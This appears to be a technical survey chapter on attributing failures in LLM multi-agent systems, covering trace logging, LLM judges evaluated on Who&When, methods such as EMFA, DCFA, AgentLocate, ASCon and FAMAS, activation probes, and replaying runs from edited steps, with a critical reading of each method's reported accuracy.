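If each message is 500 tokens long and each call reads all earlier messages, a run of 30 calls, about the average for Magentic-One in TraceElephant, has 15,000 tokens of outputs and 217,500 tokens of inputs. A program can avoid most of this repetition by saving each message once and storing a list of message identifiers for each step. These lists also provide the dependencies needed for the partial order, but only if the program saves any shortened or summarised version as a separate message, since that is what the agent read.

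Some tracing software truncates long messages, which OpenTelemetry permits. If a trace keeps only the first 1,000 characters of a message, a reader may conclude that the agent received only those characters and look for a defect in the handover. The trace should mark each truncated message and record its original length.

Privacy is the other reason content is off by default. Prompts and tool results may contain customers' personal details or a company's confidential documents. OpenTelemetry suggests recording full content directly in the trace where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, as in testing before release. For systems already in use, it recommends saving the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. Developers with permission can still read the messages.

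Chen and colleagues could protect privacy more easily because their tasks came from public benchmarks. They used a browser without personal data, filtered out file paths and possible identifiers, and checked every released trace by hand. A company with thousands of customer conversations a day could hardly check them all by hand. They also suggest replacing sensitive text with a hash, a short code computed from the text that is always the same for identical text.

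A hash can preserve some diagnostic value if the program applies it to the right piece of text. For example, if the program hashes the city separately at each step, a developer can find the step where Rome became Milan without learning either name. A hash of the whole message can't show where the city changed, because changing any word changes the hash. Hashing is also weak protection for something as easy to guess as a city, since anyone who knows the method can hash a list of cities and compare the results.

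Successful runs are useful for comparison with failed ones, although keeping only the failures would save space. DuoTrace, the method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, learns what normal runs look like and flags steps that deviate. A language model then examines those steps more closely.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even a complete trace records only the run that took place. Suppose the trace of the property report contains "Rome" in the user's request, a worked example about Milan in the agent's prompt, and "Milan" in the agent's search query. The trace shows that the agent received the example, which is a likely cause of the error, but it would be identical if the model had made the same mistake without being influenced by the example.

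If the agent had written that it chose Milan because of the example, the case would be stronger, but a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Wang notes that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning either. Only reruns without the example can settle whether it caused the choice.

Editing the recorded search query to say "Rome" wouldn't answer the question either, because the later steps in the trace are responses to Milan. As *CausalFlow* points out, changing one step means running all the later ones again. To make that possible, the trace has to include enough to restart the program partway through: the messages, the settings, and the state of any files or services the agents had already changed.

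## Language models as judges of a failed run

Giving a language model the saved log and asking which agent and step caused the failure is quicker than rerunning the later steps. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and most of them test it against the human labels in Who&When. Its logs from CaptainAgent teams are short, and those from Magentic-One are mostly longer.

### Three ways to read one log

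Suppose a user asks what museum tickets for two adults and one child cost on a Sunday, and a team of agents answers $50. The correct answer is $62. The log has eight steps:

1. A planner asks a web agent for the museum's Sunday prices.
2. The web agent opens the home page and finds no prices.
3. The planner tells it to open the ticket page.
4. The web agent quotes the page, which lists $20 and $10 for weekdays and $25 and $12 for Sundays, but reports the weekday prices.
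5. The planner passes $20 and $10 to a calculator agent.
6. The calculator agent reports a total of $50.
7. A checker confirms that the arithmetic is right.
8. The planner answers $50.

The decisive error is at step 4. Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, tested three ways a judge could find such an error.

The simplest method is to show the judge the whole log at once, which takes one call to the model. The judge often identifies the right agent but the wrong step. In this run, it might attribute the failure to the web agent at step 2, where the agent explicitly reported that it had found nothing.

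Alternatively, the judge can go step by step. It reads step 1 and answers yes or no to whether that step contains an error that could lead to a wrong solution. If the answer is no, it reads steps 1 and 2 and judges step 2, and so on until the first yes. A judge that makes no mistakes needs four calls for this log, and one that never objects needs eight. The typical error is to stop too early, for instance at step 1 because the planner did not say which page to open. If the judge wrongly objects to a harmless step with probability *f*, its chance of getting as far as step *t* is

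(1 − *f*)<sup>*t* − 1</sup>

If *f* is 10 percent, the judge reaches step 4 in 73 percent of cases but would reach step 50 of a longer log in only 0.6 percent.

Binary search is a compromise between the two. The judge reads the whole log and decides whether the error is in steps 1 to 4 or 5 to 8, then does the same with the half it chose until one step is left. Eight steps take three calls. The judge may wrongly choose the second half at the start because the false total first appears there, and it then never sees step 4 again. If each choice is right 80 percent of the time, all three are right 51 percent of the time, and all seven choices for a log of 128 steps are right 21 percent of the time.

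The procedures also differ in how many tokens they use. On the long logs, judging everything at once took about 17,000 tokens per log. Binary search took about 35,000, roughly double, as expected when the judge reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on. Going step by step took about 88,000 because the judge rereads the earlier steps at every call.

### What GPT-4o achieved in 2025

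Zhang and colleagues ran each procedure with GPT-4o, once with the correct answer to the task in the prompt and once without it:

| Accuracy in percent, with / without the correct answer | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
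| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

The paper's best-known figures, each averaged over the four settings, come from different procedures. Judging the whole log at once scored 53.5 percent on agents, and going step by step scored 14.2 percent on steps, so no procedure achieved both.

On the short logs, GPT-4o found the right step in 12.5 percent of cases when it was given the whole log at once and the answer to the task. This is below the 19.1 percent reported for a random guess, but that figure looks too high. Wang and colleagues report that the short logs have between 5 and 10 steps, with a mean of 8.7. With those lengths, a uniformly random pick would be right at most 12.6 percent of the time, so the 19.1 percent must come from some other way of guessing. GPT-4o therefore probably did about as well as chance,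 not worse.

Giving the judge the correct answer usually improved its accuracy. A judge told that the tickets cost $62 has a reason to recheck the prices, while one without that information may accept $50 and search for some other fault. Accuracy at finding the step improved most on short logs judged step by step, from 15.3 to 25.5 percent. Accuracy at finding the agent improved most with binary search on long logs, from 36.2 to 51.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues' figures include two small exceptions, although they write that the answer helped in every case. Developers can provide the answer when testing a system on tasks with known answers, but often can't when investigating a customer's complaint.

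Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and it fell more sharply for identifying the faulty step than for identifying the agent. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures had close to zero accuracy at finding the step. Stronger models helped little at first. The reasoning model o1 reached 13.8 percent on the long logs when it judged step by step, and Wang and colleagues later got the same score with GPT-5.

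A near miss can still be useful to someone who will read the log anyway. When Zhang and colleagues counted any answer within five steps of the label as correct, judging the whole log at once scored 43 percent on the long logs, compared with 4 or 5 percent otherwise. But a window of eleven steps covers a large part of many logs. In a log of 32 steps, the median length, two steps chosen at random are within five of each other 31 percent of the time.

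### Adding up the verdicts

Individual verdicts this unreliable can still be informative in aggregate. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each agent in Magentic-One was blamed across the long logs. The web agent was blamed most often under all three procedures, which matches the human labels, and two of the three also matched the labels on the top two agents.

For example, suppose four agents are responsible for 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of failures. A judge names the right agent half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. It will blame the four agents in about 37, 23, 20 and 20 percent of failed runs. The order is still right, but the judge greatly understates the worst agent's share of failures.

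Wrong verdicts are not spread evenly in practice, although the example assumes they are. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, compared five attribution methods on Who&When and found that on the long logs, four of the five got the web agent wrong most often. Their explanation is that agents which retrieve or verify information act where earlier mistakes first become visible, so the judge mistakes the symptom for the cause. If so, a judge could rank the web agent first partly because of this bias, even in a system where the web agent worked well. The result comes from a single system.

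Totals are most useful for comparison. If a developer changes the web agent's instructions and its share of the blame falls from 60 to 30 percent on the same tasks, a constant bias in the judge can't explain the drop. The drop suggests that the web agent improved only if the number of failures falls too, since its share can also shrink because other agents have become worse.

### The position in late 2026

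The most recent scores for plain prompting come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. They tested five large commercial models on part of Who&When:

| Accuracy in percent | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
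| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages imply 63 short test logs and 28 long ones. Opus 5's 35.7 percent on the long logs is 10 out of 28, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 21 to 54 percent. The gap between the best and worst of the five models is four logs on the long set and six on the short set, which is too small to rank them.

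The improvement over GPT-4o is large enough to be credible. Even the lowest score on the long logs, 7 out of 28 (25 percent), is well above GPT-4o's 9 percent or less with any of the three procedures, although the test logs were not exactly the same. Some of the gain could come from memorization, since Who&When and its labels have been public since 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training data.

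On the long logs, the commercial models scored 25 to 39 percent, which is more than a modest improvement over the 0 to 11 percent that seven small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, scored in the same comparison. Zheng and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that the commercial models only modestly outperform much smaller ones on these logs and that accuracy does not clearly grow with capability. Size made no consistent difference among the small models, but perhaps only because all seven were too weak for the task.

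Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long logs and the right step in 10, so in 13 logs it blamed the right agent for the wrong step. Some of its correct answers about agents may have been easy to get, because the web agent is so often the one labelled as at fault. The highest achievable score for steps is also below 100 percent, because people disagree about many of the labels.

### A judge with three evaluators

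Much of the research since Who&When has tried to get better verdicts from a given model by changing the procedure around it. AgentLocate, the method that Xia and colleagues propose, asks for second opinions. A judge first names an agent and a step. Three evaluators then read the same log along with the judge's answer. Each runs on the same model but has a different prompt, one neutral, one terse and one that asks for evidence first. Each gives its own answer, a reason, and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The support for agent *i* and step *t* is the summed confidence of the evaluators that chose them:

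*A*(*i*, *t*) = Σ *c*<sub>h</sub>, over all evaluators *h* that named (*i*, *t*)

In the museum log, suppose the judge attributes the failure to the web agent at step 2. One evaluator agrees with a confidence of 0.8, and the other two choose step 4 with confidences of 0.5 and 0.4. Step 4 wins because its total confidence is 0.9, against 0.8 for step 2. If the first evaluator had given a confidence of 0.95, step 2 would have won even though two of the three evaluators chose step 4. Each evaluator sets its own confidence, so a single overconfident one can decide the vote.

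AgentLocate uses the votes and reasons from one set of failed runs to train the judge by adjusting a small number of added weights. The trained judge then evaluates new logs on its own.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this raised step accuracy on the short logs from 19.0 to 38.1 percent, or from 8 to 16 of the 42 test logs. A judge trained directly on the human labels got only 10 right. This is strange because the evaluators' vote was right in only 12 of the 42. Xia and colleagues suggest that the judge learns more from the evaluators' written reasons than from a bare label. That is plausible, but the two judges differ by only six logs.

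Another of their experiments suggests that the judge's score depends considerably on chance. They varied the number of evaluators and retrained the judge each time. It got 7 logs right with one evaluator, 16 with three, 9 with five and 15 with seven. There is no obvious reason why five evaluators should do so much worse than three or seven. If the researchers chose three because it scored best on these test logs, the 38.1 percent somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy.

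The method did not solve the problem of length either. When the trained Qwen judge read whole logs at once, it found the right step in none of the 12 longest test logs.

### Following the error through the log

A second opinion from the same model can repeat the mistake in the first. Other methods give the judge a structured procedure that requires it to explain how an error reached the final answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, EMFA, which uses a series of prompts and some fixed rules.

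EMFA derives the requirements for a correct answer from the user's question and finds the last step that answers the question, which is step 8 in the museum log. It then links each step to the steps whose information it used and follows these links backwards from step 8. Step 8 used the total from step 6, step 6 used the prices from step 5, and those prices came from step 4.

Next it follows the same links forwards and marks where a deviation begins, where a step passes it on, and where a step corrects it. The failed visit to the home page at step 2 counts as corrected, because the planner sent the web agent to a better page. The weekday prices enter at step 4. Steps 5, 6 and 8 pass them on, and no step corrects them.

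EMFA keeps up to two candidates from this analysis, preferring the earliest deviation that was never repaired. For each candidate, the model evaluates whether a small repair at that step would have prevented the failure. Correct prices at step 4 would have led to $62, so step 4 is the answer.

A separate branch looks for loops, in which agents keep working on the same problem without progress, and adds up to two more candidates. The ShortsMaker run would be an obvious case. EMFA would look for the first step that started or sustained the loop, and probably name the director instead of the speaking-order rule.

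With GPT-4o and without the correct answers, EMFA found the right step in 50.0 percent of the short logs and 32.8 percent of the long ones. When the same model judged the whole log at once, it found the right step in 15.9 and 5.2 percent in the same study. Liao and colleagues claim the best step accuracy so far on Who&When. That claim is not secure, because they lead the next-best method in their comparison by two of the 58 long logs and five or six of the 126 short ones, and some of the rival scores come from those methods' own papers. The improvement over plain prompting is much larger and hard to attribute to chance.

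It is less clear which part of EMFA produces the improvement. Removing the loop branch lowered step accuracy on the short logs from 50.0 to 33.3 percent, but on the long logs it led to only one fewer correct answer, although one would expect loops to matter more in a run of 100 steps than in one of ten. Removing a branch also cuts the maximum number of candidates from four to two, so the full version may do better partly because it has more chances to include the labelled step.

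The method also did better with GPT-4o than with three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, which all scored about 40 percent on the short logs. EMFA uses written rules to divide responsibility, for example between the agent that made a plan and the one that carried it out. If the prompts and rules were developed with GPT-4o on these same logs, they may fit that model and these labels better than they would fit a developer's own system.

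### Corrections that nobody runs

DCFA, Wang and colleagues' method, relies more heavily on imagined corrections. A model first lists everything that looks wrong in the log and draws a graph of which steps depended on which. The graph should link two steps only if the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model then proposes a decisive error.

To check the proposal, DCFA writes a corrected version of every step. It takes the corrected steps up to step *i*, adds the original steps after that, and has a model predict the outcome *Y*<sup>(*i*)</sup>. A separate program turns the predicted outcome and the correct answer *Y* into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, which gives a score *S*(*i*). The value of correcting step *i* is the improvement over correcting only the steps before it:

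Δ*S*(*i*) = *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1)

The method starts at the proposed step and moves along the graph in both directions, each time to the neighbour that gives the largest improvement, until no neighbour gives any. A model then chooses among the visited steps.

In one Who&When log, a team had to find the character missing from a short program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The correct answer was a backtick, but the team answered "k". At step 8 the web agent returned an incomplete description of the language's operators, at step 9 the orchestrator passed it on unchecked, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution. DCFA, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, first proposed step 9, then switched to step 12, the labelled step.

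Both parts of the calculation have weaknesses. In the museum log, a version corrected up to step 4 would give the Sunday prices, but in the original steps that follow, the planner would still pass on $20 and $10 and the total would still be $50. The model has to ignore those steps to predict $62. The similarity score also works poorly for short answers, since "$50" and "$62" are similar text even though one is wrong.

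The method also needs to know the correct answer, so its scores can't be compared with EMFA's, which were obtained without it. In its own study, the method found the right step in 44.8 percent of the short logs and 20.7 percent of the long ones, averaged over six models. ECHO, the best earlier method tested, found it in 32.3 and 16.7 percent. Most of the gain came from the graph. The imagined corrections raised the average on the long logs by 3.45 points, or two logs in 58, and increased the time per log from about 32 seconds to 300.

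Neither EMFA nor DCFA runs the corrected program, so any conclusion that a repair would have saved the run is a model's prediction, which can be wrong in the same way as the original verdict. Liao and colleagues defend this by saying that the people who labelled Who&When also relied on judgement and did not rerun anything. This is a fair reason to use predictions to match the labels, but a developer repairing the program needs to know what actually happens after the change.

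### Narrowing a long log

Judging in stages can help with long logs even without a graph. Zhang and colleagues combined two of their basic procedures so that the judge reads the whole log once, names an agent, and then goes through only that agent's steps. In the museum log, the judge would name the web agent and then check steps 2 and 4. This takes at most three calls and leaves fewer harmless steps that the judge could wrongly pick as the error.

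On the long logs, GPT-4o's step accuracy was 12.3 percent with this two-stage method, compared with 7.9 percent when it went through every step. The method used about 149,000 tokens per log, more than the two procedures use separately. This may be because the judge raised fewer false alarms and so read further into each log before stopping. In the first stage, GPT-4o named the right agent in about 57 percent of these logs, so step accuracy could not have exceeded that even if the second stage had made no mistakes.

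The local search in DCFA narrows the log by moving between connected steps instead of keeping to one agent, so it can get from the orchestrator's step 9 to the assistant's step 12, which a search limited to the orchestrator could not reach. But it depends on the graph, and if the model misses a link while reading a long log, the search may not reach the right step.

### Which gains are comparable

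A method's score means most beside the score of a plain prompt to the same model in the same study:

| Method | Source | Model | Test logs, short and long | Correct answer given to the method | Plain prompt, step by step (percent) | Method (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLocate | Xia and colleagues | GPT-4o | 42 and 24 | No | 19.0 and 8.3 | 33.3 and 25.0 |
| EMFA | Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 126 and 58 | No | 17.8 and 6.9 | 50.0 and 32.8 |
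| DCFA | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 126 and 58 | Yes | 27.8 and 13.8 | 47.6 and 24.1 |

Each method improved on the plain prompt by more than half, and EMFA improved on it the most. The last column can't be used to rank the methods, though, because their tests differed. AgentLocate trained on some of the Who&When logs and was tested on only 66 others, while DCFA used a newer model and was given the answers.

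None of these studies applied its method to the large models that Zheng and colleagues tested. With a simple prompt, those models scored about as well on a subset of the logs as EMFA did with GPT-4o on all of them. An elaborate procedure may improve a strong model's score less than it improved GPT-4o's, or it may raise the strong model's score well above 50 percent. Until someone tests this, a developer with access to a current model has good reason to start with the simple prompt.

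### Classifiers trained on failures

A judge has to express its verdict in words, whereas a classifier trained on labelled failures scores every step and picks the one with the highest score. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) train such a classifier in *ASCon*.

ASCon converts the text of each step into a list of numbers, then updates each list with information from the steps just before and just after it. It treats the two directions separately, because earlier steps help show whether an action was reasonable and later ones show what it led to. It also combines each agent's steps into a description of that agent and uses the description to update the lists for those steps, so it can treat a sentence as normal from a planner but suspicious from a calculator.

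On a collection called TracerTraj, ASCon found the right step in 63.3 percent of failures and the right agent in 81.0 percent. The best earlier classifier scored 52.7 and 75.2 percent, and a prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 32.7 and 54.3 percent. The percentages imply 790 test logs, so these differences are well beyond sampling error.

These results don't show that ASCon would beat a judge on Who&When. ASCon was trained on logs like those in TracerTraj, whose labels come from automatic replays and planted faults, while DeepSeek had only a prompt. A classifier can learn what is typical of one collection, including how its faults were made. Jiang and colleagues combined ASCon with model judges on logs from outside ASCon's training domain, and report that this raised the judges' step accuracy by at least 12.5 points. The main obstacle for a developer is probably the training data, because few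 teams have hundreds of labelled failures of their own system.

### Reading a judge's activations

Besides testing large models, Zheng and colleagues investigated why small ones do so badly. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer transforms in turn. The researchers asked whether these activations encode the right step even when the model's answer is wrong.

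They ran each log through one of the seven small models without changing the model, and recorded the activations at the end of every step in the log. For each layer they recorded them at two places. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, for each place:

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x̂* + *b*

Here *x̂* is the list of activations, rescaled to a standard range, and *w* and *b* are weights that the probe learns from labelled logs. The probe selects the step with the highest score.

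The probes identified the right step more often than the models' own answers did. On the short logs, the probes found it in 37 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 24 percent for the best of three prompting procedures for each model. On the long logs, the probes found it in 18 to 29 percent of cases and the best prompting procedures in 4 to 18 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers show.

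A simpler possibility is that the probes learned where errors usually occur. If 40 percent of the short logs had their labelled error at the same step number, a classifier that always predicted that step would score 40 percent regardless of what the logs contained. Activations generally carry information about position, and a probe could also pick up the speaking agent or the format of its message. The smallest model's result makes this explanation more plausible. The model has only half a billion parameters and can hardly follow a long web search, yet its probe scored 25.0 percent on the long logs, getting one fewer log right than the probe for a model fourteen times its size.

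A good test would be to train a classifier on only the step number, log length and agent name. If it scored about as well as the probes, hidden knowledge would not be needed to explain the probes' performance. Zheng and colleagues report no such comparison. Testing the probes on logs from a different multi-agent system would also help, since typical positions should differ between systems.

Choosing the best of many probes may also have inflated the reported accuracy. A model with 24 layers has 48 places to put a probe, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose which result to report. Suppose every probe had a true accuracy of 15 percent. If the 48 results were independent, the best one would get at least 8 of the 28 long logs (29 percent) right about nine times in ten. Probes in neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real effect would be smaller, and there would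 be none if the researchers chose the place using only the training logs.

Their second experiment, which they call grafting, tries to make the model state what its activations contain. The researchers look for two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one place in the text to another. Heads in one group, the locators, concentrate on the labelled step in many of the training logs. Heads in the other, the writers, contribute most to the step number that the model gives as its answer. On a new log the locators vote for a step, and the researchers push the writers' output towards that step's number:

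*z* ← *z* + β (‖*z*<sub>last</sub>‖ / ‖*v*‖) *v*

In this formula, *z* is a writer's output, *v* is the direction that makes the chosen number more likely, and β sets the strength of the push. The ratio keeps the push in proportion to the size of the attention layer's normal output, *z*<sub>last</sub>.

Grafting raised step accuracy above the best prompt for all seven models, to between 22 and 38 percent on the short logs and between 11 and 29 percent on the long ones, so the vote can improve a model's answer. The vote could still come from heads that favour a common position, because such heads would also have matched many labels in training, and writing their vote into the answer would improve it too. Grafting needs no label for the log it is judging, but choosing the heads requires labelled logs, which the prompted models did not have.

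With prompting alone, large models did better than the best probes on the same test logs. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52.4 percent on the short logs, compared with 47.6 percent for the best probe, and Opus 4.8 reached 39.3 percent on the long logs, compared with 28.6 percent. A small model with a probe could still suit a company that must keep its logs on its own computers, if someone there has time to label a few dozen failures first.

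## Running the system again: repeated runs, edited steps and repairs

By running the system again, a developer can observe some of what they would otherwise have to infer from judges, classifiers and probes. They can rerun a task unchanged to see which actions tend to occur in failed runs, or edit one step and let the agents continue from there. To test a repair, the developer has to change a prompt or rule and run whole tasks again.

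### Counting which actions go with failure

Spectrum-based fault localisation is an established way to find bugs in ordinary software. It runs many tests, records which parts of the program each test used, and gives each part a score that rises the more closely its use goes with failure. One common score is the Ochiai formula:

*S* = *n*<sub>cf</sub> / √((*n*<sub>cf</sub> + *n*<sub>uf</sub>) × (*n*<sub>cf</sub> + *n*<sub>cs</sub>))

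Here *n*<sub>cf</sub> is the number of failed runs that used the part, *n*<sub>uf</sub> is the number of failed runs that did not use it, and *n*<sub>cs</sub> is the number of successful runs that used it.

In a multi-agent system, the parts can be the agents' actions. Suppose a developer runs the museum ticket task ten times and six runs fail:

| Action | Failed runs with it (of 6) | Successful runs with it (of 4) | Ochiai score |
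|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent reports the weekday prices | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Planner asks for the museum's prices | 6 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Web agent opens an old copy of the page | 2 | 0 | 0.58 |

The formula ranks the real mistake first, but only narrowly. The planner's request scores 0.77, even though it occurs in every run and so doesn't help explain why only some runs fail. If nine of the ten runs had failed, the request would have scored 0.95.

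A high score also doesn't show that an action caused the failures. Suppose the checker asks for a second look whenever a price seems odd. This request would appear in most of the failed runs and few of the successful ones, but removing it would lead to more failures. Chance can produce a high score too. An action that occurs in six of the ten runs and is unrelated to the outcome will appear in at least five of the six failed runs about 12 percent of the time. Among 20 such actions, two or three would probably look as suspicious as the weekday prices.

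The method also can't single out anything that stays the same in every run. The speaking-order rule in ShortsMaker applies whether or not a run fails, so comparing runs of the same program gives no evidence against it.

### FAMAS and its formula

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts this technique to multi-agent systems under the name FAMAS. After a run fails, FAMAS repeats the task 20 times. Two runs rarely word the same action the same way, so a language model breaks each log into triples of agent, action and resulting state, then groups the triples that mean the same thing. For example, two differently worded searches that return the same wrong page become one item.

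FAMAS scores each item with

*S* = α × *K* × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

The core, *K*, is an older formula called Kulczynski2:

*K* = ½ × (*n*<sub>cf</sub> / (*n*<sub>cf</sub> + *n*<sub>uf</sub>) + *n*<sub>cf</sub> / (*n*<sub>cf</sub> + *n*<sub>cs</sub>))

It averages the share of failed runs that contain the action and the share of runs with the action that failed. FAMAS adjusts the counts so that a run in which the action occurs *f* times counts as λ<sup>*f* − 1</sup>, with λ set to 0.9. This reduces the weight of routine actions, such as planning, that recur in every run. β is the action's share of all the agent's actions, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which it took the action. Both are meant to keep busy agents from obscuring rarely used ones.

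The remaining factor rewards repetition within the failed run:

α = 1 + log<sub>1/λ</sub>(*f*)

α affects the score much more than its place in the formula suggests. It is 1 for an action that occurs once, 7.6 for one that occurs twice and 11.4 for one that occurs three times, while the β and γ terms together can at most multiply a score by four. FAMAS therefore tends to give higher scores to actions the agents repeated. This is often sensible, because agents tend to retry what isn't working, but Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps more often in its successful runs than in its failed ones.

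Ge and colleagues report that FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6 percent of the 184 Who&When logs and the right action in 29.3 percent. On the short logs it identified the right action in 23.8 percent of cases, slightly below the 25.5 percent that GPT-4o reached by going step by step with the correct answer. GPT-4o with the correct answer is the fair comparison because FAMAS also requires knowing which runs succeeded. On the long logs FAMAS identified the right action in 41.4 percent of cases, while none of GPT-4o's three basic procedures exceeded 9 percent.

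Ge and colleagues attribute FAMAS's good result on long logs to the richer behaviour available for comparison. The scoring probably explains part of the result too. In their example, an agent makes the same poor web search at steps 3 and 21, and FAMAS treats both as one item. FAMAS is marked correct if it names that item, whereas a judge has to give the step number.

The reruns may also contribute less than the method's name implies. FAMAS found 54 actions with 20 reruns and still found an average of 46 with five. Kulczynski2 alone found 39. Adding β and γ raised this to 43, and the terms that depend on repetition added the other 11. Applying the formula to the failed log without reruns would show how much the reruns add.

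Some of these tasks may never have succeeded. One classic formula, Tarantula, never identified the right action in the short logs, which Ge and colleagues attribute mainly to its dependence on successful runs. If every run of a task fails, Kulczynski2 only ranks actions by how many runs contain them. The reruns also came from rebuilt systems, apparently with Qwen2.5-72B instead of the original GPT-4o, and a different model may fail at the same task for different reasons.

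The analysis took an average of 38 minutes for a short log and 248 minutes for a long one. The reruns took 136 of those 248 minutes, and extracting actions from the logs took most of the rest.

### Replaying a run from an edited step

Editing a step tests a suspicion more directly. The developer restores the system to its state just before that step, changes one message, and has the agents redo everything that follows. This carries out the hypothetical experiment in the definition of a decisive error. In the museum run, the developer could go back to step 3 and tell the web agent to use the prices for the day the user named.

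The published Who&When logs lack the saved state needed to replay a run, such as a web agent's browsing history, so Ma and colleagues reran the tasks with a program that saved a checkpoint at every step.

The DoVer method (for "do-then-verify") automates the whole procedure. A language model first divides a failed run into attempts, each starting when the orchestrator makes a new plan. For each attempt, it identifies a suspected agent and step and gives a reason. Based on this hypothesis, it edits either an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent or the orchestrator's plan. The multi-agent system then runs from the edited message to the end, three times for each edit.

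GPT-5 judged whether the agents had carried out the edit. For GAIA tasks, it also checked how many of up to five milestones, taken from a human solution, they had reached. Progress is the number of additional milestones reached divided by the total. DoVer counts a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer than two succeed but at least two carry out the edit, the suspicion is partly confirmed when those runs make more than 20 percent progress and refuted otherwise. All other cases are inconclusive.

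| Failed tasks from | Edits tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive | Successful reruns (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench part | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 | 17.6 |
| Who&When, GAIA part | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 | 17.6 |
| Other easy GAIA tasks | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 27.5 |

Of these 234 suspicions, the reruns confirmed 49, refuted 46 and left 123 undecided. Suspicions often stayed undecided because the agents did not follow the edited instruction, for example when the web agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page.

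In one case, rerunning the system refuted the model's diagnosis. The task was to find the scheduled arrival time of the Tri-Rail train that carried the most passengers on a certain day. The model suspected that the web agent had failed to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. The edit told the agent to open the file, and the agent did so, but the runs still failed. A judge working only from the log would not have had this result to correct its diagnosis.

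A refutation is less certain when a run contains several mistakes. In the earlier example of two wrongly copied city populations, correcting the first figure leaves the answer wrong if the agent miscopies the second again. DoVer could then count the first suspicion as refuted even though the mistake was real and needed fixing.

### How many failed runs recovered

Ma and colleagues summarise these results by saying that DoVer recovered 18 to 28 percent of failed trials. A trial is one attempt within a run, and a run with four attempts received four edits, so the figure isn't the share of failed tasks that DoVer recovered. In the GAIA part of Who&When, the 16 confirmed edits belong to at most 16 of the 25 tasks that received edits.

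Some of these successes would have happened without an edit. Ma and colleagues used 57 Who&When tasks that had all failed in the original dataset, but five succeeded when rerun to collect checkpoints. That is about 9 percent, half of DoVer's rate on the same tasks. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from fresh runs and the other from runs resumed partway through. The right baseline would be replays from the same checkpoints without the edits, which the paper's main results don't include.

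They do include two other comparisons. In one, a model criticised the final answer and revised it. In the other, the agents received the criticism as a message and worked for one more round. Neither rescued any of 26 failed GAIA tasks, but this doesn't show how often rerunning the system from the middle would have succeeded by luck.

The missing baseline matters most for DoVer's best result. On GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems, 49 percent of the edited reruns succeeded. The agents had solved 2,186 of the 2,400 problems on the first attempt, so many of the 214 failures may have been unlucky runs on problems they could usually solve.

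### Edits that supply the answer

An edit can also make a run succeed for a reason unrelated to the suspected mistake. Suppose someone goes back to step 7 of the museum run, where the checker confirms the arithmetic, and inserts the message "The Sunday total is $62". The planner answers $62 and the run succeeds every time. Under the rule of two successes in three, step 7 counts as the faulty step, even though the checker was right about the arithmetic and the web agent made the mistake at step 4.

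Less blatant hints have the same effect. The planner's original request for Sunday prices was clear, but telling the web agent to read the second column of the table would still rescue the run, by working around the agent's tendency to misread tables. DoVer edits only what the orchestrator writes, so it can rescue a run from another agent's mistake only in this indirect way. A successful rerun shows that the new message was enough to recover the run at that point, but it doesn't show that the old message was wrong.

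A developer can guard against this by keeping the answer, and any fact the agents had not yet found, out of the edit. The developer can also check the edit by trying the same wording on another task. For example, "Use the prices for the day the user named" could help with a question about any museum, but "$62" would not.

### Reruns as a check on attribution

Chen and colleagues used reruns for a narrower purpose, to improve a model's answer about which step was decisive. The model explored the full trace, proposed candidate steps, and then reran the system from those steps to test them.

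Average step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, and agent accuracy from 65.9 to 66.7 percent. The paper describes the gain in step accuracy as 10 percent, which is a relative increase. The percentages imply two more correct steps in each of the three systems, or six in 220 runs. When the model did not have the correct answer to the task, the gain was half as large.

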